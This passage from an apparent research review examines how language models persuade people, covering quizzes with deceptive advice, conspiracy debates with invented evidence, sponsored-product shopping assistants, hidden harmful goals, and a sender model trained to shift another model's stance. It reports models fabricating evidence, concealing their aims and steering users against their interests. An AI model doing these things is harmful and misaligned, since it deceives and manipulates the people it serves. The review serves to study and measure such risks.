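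Base-rate neglect isn't divisible, because even an empty message pulls the judge's starting point towards even odds. With *b* = 0.5, the prosecutor wins a conviction 76% of the time if he presents his investigation straight away, 87% if he sends one empty message first, 93% after two and 96% after three. With enough empty messages, he can get as close to 100% as he likes. Kobayashi suggests that such extreme outcomes may be unnatural, and that avoiding them may require a limit on the number of steps or a different updating rule. The effect is much smaller with the milder neglect that Augenblick and colleagues measured in card experiments. With *b* = 0.98, six empty messages would raise the conviction rate only from 60.5% to 63.5%.

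Levy and colleagues describe a receiver with correlation neglect who can get all her signals at once, and their order makes no difference. A language model could therefore exploit correlation neglect with one long reply, but it would need several messages to gain from conservatism or base-rate neglect in the ways described above.

The gains from spreading evidence out also depend on how people carry their beliefs from one message to the next. If someone updates like a Bayesian throughout the conversation and distorts only her final conclusion, the sender gains nothing by splitting his message. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* cites an experiment in which people's conclusions often changed with the order of the signals. But it also cites one in which many people's updates depended on more than their previous belief and the new signal, contrary to the assumption in its main model.

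No experiment has tied a language model's success to any of these effects. Conversations have persuaded people more than single messages from the same models, but they also gave the models a chance to answer objections. A proper test would present the same claims in the same words, either all at once or over several turns, without letting the model adapt to people's replies.

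## Do false claims persuade people as well as true ones?

People who talked to expert persuaders and models about policy rarely noticed inaccurate claims, so a model might persuade just as well by making things up. Researchers need questions with known answers to see whether people end up closer to the truth or further from it.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and others asked about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. One in five quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question by text with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

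For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew the right answer, except on questions about the future, where the recent trend was used instead. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", but nobody told them that about half of the advice would be deceptive. Claude's instructions allowed it to lie, and in one conversation it claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship.

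| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 when it lied. But people working alone were right 70% of the time, so accuracy could rise by at most 30 points and could fall by as many as 70. Honest advice eliminated 41% of the wrong answers people would otherwise have given, while deceptive advice eliminated 22% of the right ones. By that measure, honest advice was more persuasive, perhaps because many people who had the right answer knew it well.

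More worryingly, quiz takers with Claude were more confident than those who worked alone but slightly less accurate. Averaged over honest and deceptive advice, they were right 68.8% of the time, yet their average confidence was 78.9 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for people working alone. A Bayesian who knows how often her partner lies becomes more confident on average only if she is also right more often. The quiz takers didn't know how often Claude lied, so they may have trusted it too much. They also had to spend longer on each question than people working alone, which may have made them feel surer.

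### When does listening lose money?

Schoenegger and colleagues say that deceptive persuasion lowered earnings, but the payment rule makes this effect hard to measure. About 700 quiz takers with a persuader competed for 50 bonuses of £10, so as a group they earned the same total however well they did. The 180 who worked alone competed separately for 25 bonuses, so each was about twice as likely to win one.

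Suppose instead that every correct answer pays £1. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth a penny per question. If a share *d* of the advice is deceptive, a quiz taker with Claude gains 12.2(1 − *d*) pence and loses 15.1*d* pence per question, on average. She breaks even when

$$d=\frac{12.2}{12.2+15.1}\approx 0.45$$

The same calculation works for the human persuaders and for DeepSeek v3. Schoenegger and colleagues tested DeepSeek in a second experiment that included questions about finance and conspiracies. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when honest and lowered it by 17.5 points when deceptive.

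| Share of advice that is deceptive | Human | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.2p | +9.5p | +5.7p |
| 25% | +3.9p | +5.4p | +1.9p |
| 50% | 0.0p | −1.5p | −4.6p |
| 75% | −3.9p | −8.3p | −11.1p |
| Break-even share | 50% | 45% | 32% |

Half of the advice in the experiment was deceptive, so the estimate for Claude is a small loss, which could easily be due to chance. Sampling error alone puts Claude's break-even share anywhere from about 33% to 57%, treating the group averages as independent. The choice of questions also matters, because people who already know an answer can hardly gain from advice but can still be misled. Without the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own, honest advice from Claude added 15.3 points and deceptive advice took away 10.9, which moves the break-even share to 58%.

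This experiment therefore shows that people would do worse by listening to Claude if it lied often enough and they kept trusting it as much. It doesn't show that they did worse, on average, when Claude was honest half of the time. A Bayesian who knew the share of deceptive advice would adjust her trust and never do worse on average by listening. If 90% of the advice were deceptive, she could do very well by choosing the opposite of what Claude recommended.

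### How far should a Bayesian trust a possible liar?

Suppose a chatbot knows the right answer to a question with two options. It argues for the right one with probability *h* and for the wrong one otherwise, and it argues equally well either way. If the reader can't check any of its claims, the arguments tell her nothing beyond which side the chatbot has taken. Her odds on the recommended answer become

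$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{h}{1-h}$$

| Chance that the chatbot is honest | Belief in the recommended answer, starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

The number of claims doesn't appear in the formula, so a twentieth claim shouldn't move her any further.

The table also shows why believing a falsehood can be reasonable. If the chatbot is honest 90% of the time, a reader who starts at 30% confidence should move to 79%, even when the chatbot is lying. Being equally persuaded by its true and false claims therefore isn't evidence that she is biased. But she would be wrong to keep trusting a chatbot at the 90% rate when she knows that it lies half of the time.

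A chatbot might be honest about almost everything but deceive people who ask about its operator's products. Most people's experience gives them some reason to trust chatbots, and an operator who instructs one to lie on a single subject takes advantage of that trust.

Some quiz takers adjusted as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question. In a follow-up analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues found that people became less likely over time to follow a model's deceptive advice, but no less likely to follow its honest advice. People who had already resisted a false argument from a model were much less likely to follow that model afterwards, and a Bayesian who caught her partner lying would also become more sceptical.

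### Do reasons make a false label more convincing?

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong, but participants learned this only at the end. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

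Danry and colleagues estimated that a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong labels also lowered belief in true headlines, especially when they came with an explanation.

These readers may have taken a specific explanation as a sign that the system had checked the claim, which would often be sensible with a human fact-checker. They had no reason to think that the system could explain either answer equally well. If they had known that, the explanation shouldn't have made them more likely to believe the answer.

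People found false explanations for false headlines less convincing when the explanations didn't logically support the label. A reader can check an argument's logic without knowing whether its facts are true, so it makes sense that people resisted bad logic better than invented facts.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This could happen even if lies are no more convincing, because deceptive explanations have more room to change ratings if people tend to lean toward the correct answer at first. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only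 the 589 people who rated headlines and draws the same conclusion.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, avoided most of this problem by studying people whose belief started near the middle of the scale. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed the theory with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

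In the first, second and fourth experiments, the models' instructions explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o retrained to remove its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the fourth used four newer models.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
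| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Both versions of GPT-4o were about as persuasive for the theories as against them. The standard version's safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. (None of the experiments had a control group without persuasion. The gap between the two directions is therefore well established, but its division into a rise and a fall assumes that people wouldn't have changed their minds anyway.)

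A Bayesian who understood how these chatbots worked would on average move away from a false theory, even if half of the chatbots argued for it. Averaged over both directions, belief rose by 0.8 points with the first version of GPT-4o and fell by 0.5 with the second, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. So the conversations changed many people's minds without bringing them closer to the truth on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and that the information might be inaccurate, but they didn't know its side had been chosen at random. They may have trusted it too much and updated sensibly given that trust. Consistent with this, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued.

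The invented evidence doesn't seem to have put people off. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, but in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, they rated the models that argued against the theories more favourably. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why people might accept arguments with invented evidence. Ten people thought aloud while reading deceptive arguments on social issues, and a plausible overall story could persuade readers who distrusted its details.

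The truth did have some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Part of this gap may reflect where people started, since the average initial belief was 55 and more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

The other advantage was in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that proportion rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment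 posted anything.

### What happens when models may use only true claims?

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against a theory, its effect hardly changed, going from 12.9 points to 11.0.

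The instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories in two ways. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as assigned, and belief fell by 14.4 points. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, which was 64% of its effect when it was free to lie. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4.3 points of the 7.3-point drop in its overall effect, and the conversations in which it failed to argue its side account for the rest.

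These figures compare groups that Costello and colleagues recruited separately. The average age was 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third, which they hadn't preregistered. But the difference between the figures is large, and the model's claims became more accurate at the same time.

The model achieved the remaining 7.6 points with mostly true claims. A model can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation, just as the prosecutor showed only the clues that pointed to guilt. When the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points with the first version of GPT-4o and 11.5 with the second, close to the overall averages. Those conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them, but checking each claim separately would not have protected people from the arguments.

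GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, mostly refused to promote the theories even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for it, and declined outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A developer can therefore build a capable model that largely resists such instructions, although the other three companies' models didn't.

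But telling a model to be truthful doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The models mainly used facts and evidence, and they changed people's preferences. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-wing candidates.

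Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), point out that the models made these inaccurate claims even when explicitly instructed to remain truthful. They suggest that the models may have inherited an imbalance in what they "know". If so, a model can mislead voters without anyone intending it, and a voter who trusts both sides' chatbots equally will be misled more often by one of them.

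The voter study doesn't show whether the inaccurate claims persuaded people better than the accurate ones, because the researchers didn't assign accuracy at random. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose, but a commentator for Science Media Centre Spain notes that neither study claims that inaccurate information persuades better.

### Do corrections undo the effect?

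After a model argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information. A new GPT-4o conversation then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 after the model gave invented evidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, then fell to 10 after the correction.

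A Bayesian who learned that the evidence was invented would return to her original level of belief, and the rebuttal could then lower it further. On average, people did end up below where they started, so the false beliefs weren't hard to correct. But in the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below where they started, about twice as far as those who were misled and then corrected. The false arguments may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have been less persuasive because it addressed only particular claims. To tell which, researchers would have to give the same rebuttal to people who had never heard the false arguments.

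The conditions were also unusually favourable for correction, because it came immediately and the model giving it had the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Outside an experiment, a fact-checker would rarely see the conversation, and would have little to rebut if every claim in it were true.

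## Do people discount a message when they know the sender's aim?

A reader who knows which side a chatbot is arguing for can allow for that, even if all its claims are true. In theory, she should give little weight to claims she can't check and assume that the facts it left out were unfavourable to that side.

Depending on the experiment, researchers tell people that a machine wrote the message, that the sender wants something, or how the sender chose its facts. A Bayesian would care that a machine wrote the message only if she thought machines were more or less accurate than people, or had different aims. The sender's aim always matters to her, but she may not know how much to discount the message unless she also knows how the sender chose its facts.

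Suppose the prosecutor shows the judge seven clues that point to guilt. As before, each clue is right 60% of the time, and the judge's prior is 0.3.

| What the judge knows about the clues | Her belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| There were only these seven | 88% |
| He picked them from ten, and the rest pointed to innocence | 68% |
| He picked them from fourteen | 30% |
| He picked them from twenty | 4% |

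If she knows only that he wants a conviction, she can tell that 88% is probably too high, but not whether the right answer is 68% or 4%.

### Labels for AI authorship

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (−1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8).

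Other research finds that such labels make people think less of the source. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in the people and organisations that used it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI. People can rate a source lower and still find its facts convincing, so these findings don't contradict Gallegos and colleagues.

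An AI label might make people less suspicious of the sender's motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people attributed weaker ulterior motives to an AI than to a human, even when the researchers drew attention to such motives for both.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. The model used the fact-based instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation study.

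| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no practical difference, probably because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of people knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Yet the European Union's AI Act has required this kind of disclosure from chatbot providers since August 2026.

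The fuller disclosure was a card telling people that the chatbot's goal was to make them support the policy, that it would use facts and expert opinions, and that it had instructions not to reveal its goal. This disclosure halved the effect, reducing it by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (4.4 to 9.2). People who saw the card said they argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

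It isn't clear which part of the card mattered. Everyone in the experiment, even those who saw no disclosure, was told that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so most people could have guessed the aim. The card stated the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim. A Bayesian might well respond to the attempt at concealment, since a campaign that hides its goal may be hiding other things.

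The experiment also doesn't show whether people discounted enough. A Bayesian who knew that the chatbot would argue for the policy whatever the evidence shouldn't become more favourable on average, so the remaining 6.3 points suggest that people discounted too little. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been unusually persuasive, and the evidence may have been better than readers had reason to expect. They also had no group without a persuasive conversation, and they measured agreement with a policy, which isn't a probability. Some of the drop might not be real discounting either, because people who have been warned about a chatbot may not like to admit that it changed their minds.

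A warning had less effect on the conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*. Their belief fell by 9.1 points when they were warned that the AI would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 points in the standard version. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, but the estimated chance that the warning cut the effect by more than half was 3% or less. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't detectably weaken the effect either.

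These people learned the chatbot's goal but didn't see its instructions, which may explain the difference. They may also have had less reason to discount what they heard, since there is plenty of good evidence against a typical conspiracy theory.

### Shopping assistants with products to push

Most people expect political campaigners to argue for one side, but shoppers may not expect the same of an assistant that offers to help them choose a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US picked a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly chose one in five products to be "sponsored", so sponsorship carried no information about quality. Some readers used a search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

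| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged over everyone. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

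The share choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but they may not have caused the difference, which could be chance. If we treat the groups as independent, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so they may have helped somewhat. The groups also came from separate experiments about two weeks apart.

A reader may do best to choose a sponsored book if the assistant truthfully explains why it suits her taste and tells her little about the others. But if she knows which books the assistant is promoting, she should also be suspicious of its criticism of the rest. The assistant has a reason to make those books sound dull, so a dull description is no longer a bad sign. The assistants described unsponsored books more flatly and added caveats to them far more often. These two differences were the strongest predictors of choosing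 a sponsored book, although the researchers didn't vary them at random.

There is some evidence that people didn't fully take the labels into account. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them about the promotion and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whose chatbot had promoted books, both with and without the warning and labels. People who had already taken the sponsorship into account should have had less reason to change their minds. However, the debriefing also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which the labels had not.

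Shoppers can know that an assistant is biased without knowing in which direction. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 British participants to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels after chatting with GPT-4, which had been instructed to favour one of them without lying. Switching the favoured novel changed about 36% of choices.

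Despite the paper's title, everyone had read that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, though they didn't know which novel it favoured. The assistant mentioned that novel about 1.7 times as often as the other, yet 39% of people said afterwards that it hadn't tried to influence them. The steering also worked on those who noticed it, perhaps because people without a strong preference had little to lose by following a biased suggestion. The purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers had picked two similar novels.

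### Does hiding the incentive matter?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

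| Version | Switched to a harmful option, money | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 42% |

The paper gives two different figures for some of the financial results. The list of tactics made no clear difference. Most people found the manipulative versions helpful. In the financial decisions, though, signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13% of people who used the version without the tactics and 29% of people who used the version with them.

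The experiment shows that a chatbot with a harmful goal gives more harmful advice and that people often take it. It doesn't show how much the secrecy contributed, because no participant knew the chatbot had that goal. The helpful chatbot differed in its messages as well as its goal. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers need to keep the chatbot's instructions fixed and tell only some people about them, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

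People might still learn a chatbot's aim from experience if no one discloses it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an adviser. On the first four questions, the adviser always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

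People who saw the answers therefore learned a good deal from only a few questions. People who didn't see them weren't necessarily irrational, since they had little way of telling which kind of adviser they had. Most users are in the same position when they ask a chatbot about politics, or about a product they will never compare with the alternatives.

### When disclosure changes the adviser

Disclosing a human adviser's conflict of interest can make the judgments of the people they advise worse. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to compensate.

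Suppose an adviser with a secret incentive tells a guesser that a jar holding $20 holds $24, and she believes him. Her guess is $4 too high. If he instead discloses his incentive and then says the jar holds $30, and she subtracts $4, her guess is $6 too high. A Bayesian who understood how advisers respond to disclosure would subtract the full $10.

Most experiments with chatbots don't test how a sender might adjust to disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about which disclosure a person had seen, so it couldn't argue harder to compensate. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the models used almost the same tactics with and without labels, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. If the law required fuller disclosure, operators could rewrite their chatbots' instructions to recover some of the lost persuasive effect. Disclosure may therefore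 protect people less in practice than in experiments with a fixed chatbot.

### Does an opposing persuader restore the balance?

Someone else could show people what a persuader left out, so that they don't have to work it out themselves. In theory, this works very well against selection neglect. For example, a defence lawyer could present the clues that the prosecutor hides from the judge who takes clues at face value.

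| Who presents the ten clues | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor only | 88% | 41% |
| Prosecutor, and a defence lawyer with room for only two clues | 51% | 69% |
| Prosecutor and a defence lawyer, with no limit | 15% | 78% |

When both sides can present everything, the judge does exactly as well as one who infers what is missing, because no evidence is hidden for her to overlook. The middle row shows that an opponent who has less time or knows fewer facts restores only part of the balance. A person arguing against a chatbot that makes several times as many claims could easily be in this position.

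Other biases persist even when both sides argue their case. Suppose six clues point to guilt and four to innocence, which should leave the judge 49% sure of guilt. If both sides state every clue three times and she counts each repetition as new evidence, her belief rises to 83%, because the repetition triples the small advantage of the side with more clues. If both sides can invent evidence and she believes them equally, their claims cancel out and she learns nothing beyond her prior.

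The Amazon shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave a summary more weight when they read it before the reviews, so people who hear both sides may still be swayed more by the side they hear first.

Costello and colleagues' corrections are an encouraging example of an opposing persuader, although that opponent always had the last word.

An opponent also has to be independent of the sender. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI agent joined the conversation and could argue against the persuader. The title suggests that people may go along with a persuader who appears to win over another listener. A sender who controls both agents could stage a debate in which the opponent gives in.

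Researchers could adapt the set-up in *Confirmation bias* (2025) to test real competition. Some participants in that study saw two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer to a question, before discussing the question with the model. Researchers could show people one argument or both, and tell half of each group how the model chose its facts. If selection neglect is the main problem, that information should improve accuracy for people who see one side but add little for those who see both.

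## Can a sender learn a receiver's biases?

In most of the calculations so far, the prosecutor knew exactly how the judge departed from Bayes' rule. A real sender has to find this out. He can study people's past choices, practise on a simulated receiver, or let people reward the messages they like and then produce more of those. A model that has learned which messages work can exploit a bias that nobody has identified.

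### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the prosecutor may face any of three judges from the earlier examples: one who under-reacts to evidence (*a* = 0.5), a Bayesian, or one who over-reacts (*a* = 2). The table shows how often he wins a conviction with the best investigation for each judge.

| Investigation designed for | Under-reacting judge | Bayesian judge | Over-reacting judge |
|---|---|---|---|
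| Under-reacting judge | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Bayesian judge | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Over-reacting judge | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The sender wins nothing if he overestimates how easy the judge is to persuade, but if he underestimates it, he still wins, only less often than he could have.

It is risky for a sender to exploit a bias that only some people have. If some judges over-react, the rest are Bayesian, and the sender can't tell them apart, designing for over-reaction is worthwhile only when more than 79% of them over-react (0.60/0.76). Knowing the average bias may not help much either. Most of Enke's participants showed either complete selection neglect or none, so a message designed for the average participant would suit almost none of them.

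Real people don't switch from acquitting to convicting at an exact threshold, so mistakes usually cost a sender less than the table suggests. In 2023, Yu, Tang and colleagues, in *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning*, simulated receivers who usually, but not always, pick the better option. If one option's expected payoff is higher by $\Delta$, the odds of choosing it are

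$$e^{\beta\Delta}$$

With $\beta$ = 20 and payoffs between 0 and 1, a receiver chooses an option that is better by 0.1 with odds of about 7 to 1. Against such a receiver, a policy designed for the most reliable choosers earned 72% of the best policy's payoff. Against the most reliable choosers, the policy designed for $\beta$ = 20 earned 81% of the best payoff.

### Fitting a model to people's choices

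Yu and colleagues then tried this with real people, in a problem similar to the prosecutor's. Online workers saw the result of a product's inspection and decided whether to buy the product, which could be good or bad. They knew how common good products were and how often the inspection gave each result for good and bad products. The sender wanted them to buy every time.

In the first phase, 100 workers made 20 decisions each. The researchers used 80% of these decisions to fit models of how people choose and the rest to test them. The models included a neural network and Tang and Ho's model, which has noisy choices and distorted probabilities. They then designed inspections to suit each model and tried them on 200 new workers.

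| Model of the receiver | Choices predicted correctly | Sales when the inspection suits this model | Workers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 56% | 52% | 0.634 |
| Tang and Ho's | 74% | 62% | 0.565 |
| Neural network | 77% | 67% | 0.532 |

Inspections designed for Bayesians hardly beat random ones, which sold 49%. The neural network's inspections sold 14 percentage points more than the Bayesian design, and Tang and Ho's much simpler model achieved about two-thirds of that gain. A sender may therefore not need a very detailed model of human error.

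Learning how people choose seems mostly to have let the sender recover sales that he had been losing because people are unpredictable. These gains don't show that he got more from people than he could have got from Bayesians. In Yu and colleagues' simulations of similar problems, the best policy led to a sale about 75% of the time with perfect Bayesians, compared with 67% for the best policy with real workers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems weren't identical.

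The workers' average payoff was 16% lower with the neural network's inspections than with those designed for Bayesians. Nobody in the experiment decided without an inspection result, so we can't tell whether the workers would have done better by ignoring the results. Yu and colleagues suggest that regulators could forbid policies that leave receivers much worse off than a policy designed for Bayesians would.

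The workers saw probabilities and a test result, whereas *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) studied choices based on ordinary language. One participant, the expert, saw seven real Booking.com reviews of a hotel with their scores, and sent a partner one of the reviews without its score. The partner then took the hotel or stayed at home. If she took it, her payoff was a randomly chosen score from the seven, minus 8. The expert earned a point whenever she took the hotel. Each pair played ten rounds with different hotels. The final data cover 408 pairs, plus a test set of 101 pairs who saw different hotels.

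The partners took 7.2 hotels out of ten on average, although only six had an average score above 8. A Bayesian might have taken even more, so the extra hotels aren't enough to show that the partners were manipulated. Someone who knew that the average score across all the hotels was 8.01, but learned nothing from the reviews, would have done best to take every hotel.

Apel and colleagues found that they could predict people's later choices from the reviews they read and how they had played so far. The best predictors combined a neural network that followed the rounds in order with hand-defined features of the text. The researchers didn't use these predictions to choose which review to send, so the study doesn't show how much a sender would gain from them.

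As the game went on, the experts exaggerated more and their partners took fewer hotels. The partners may have been learning to distrust the experts, or just getting better at reading reviews. If distrust was the reason, a sender who acts on a model learned from his receivers' past behaviour also changes how they respond, and the model becomes out of date.

Apel and colleagues also ran versions in which the expert sent a numerical score. People's behaviour was closer to the theoretical equilibrium of a simplified game when they communicated in words than when they used numbers, which is some evidence against assuming that ordinary language makes people less rational.

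### Practising on a simulated receiver

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to train a sender against a language model instead. Cheng and You did this with a reward that is simple to state. The receiver model reports its stance on a claim, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the sender's reward is

$$r=v(a)-v_0$$

where $v(a)$ is the score for the receiver's final stance $a$ and $v_0$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on the message. The reward doesn't depend on whether the message is true or whether the receiver ends up with a more accurate belief.

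The sender was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model trained on about 2,700 examples from online debates and similar sources. The receiver during training was always Llama-3.1-8B. Cheng and You then measured how far the sender moved this receiver and two others, with a single message and over three rounds. The table gives results for one of their two training methods, and the other did about as well.

| Receiver | One message, before training | After | Three rounds, before training | After |
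|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Over three rounds against Llama-3.1-8B, training nearly doubled the sender's effect. The trained sender was almost as persuasive as Llama-3.3-70B, an untrained model more than 20 times its size, which scored 0.44. It was still far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender tested, which scored 1.27.

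The sender also improved against the two receivers it hadn't trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the choice of receiver affected how far the stance moved much more than training did. Before any training, the small sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points with one message, while DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.23. Language models of similar size differ so much in how easily they change their stance that we have little reason to expect any one of them to respond as a person would.

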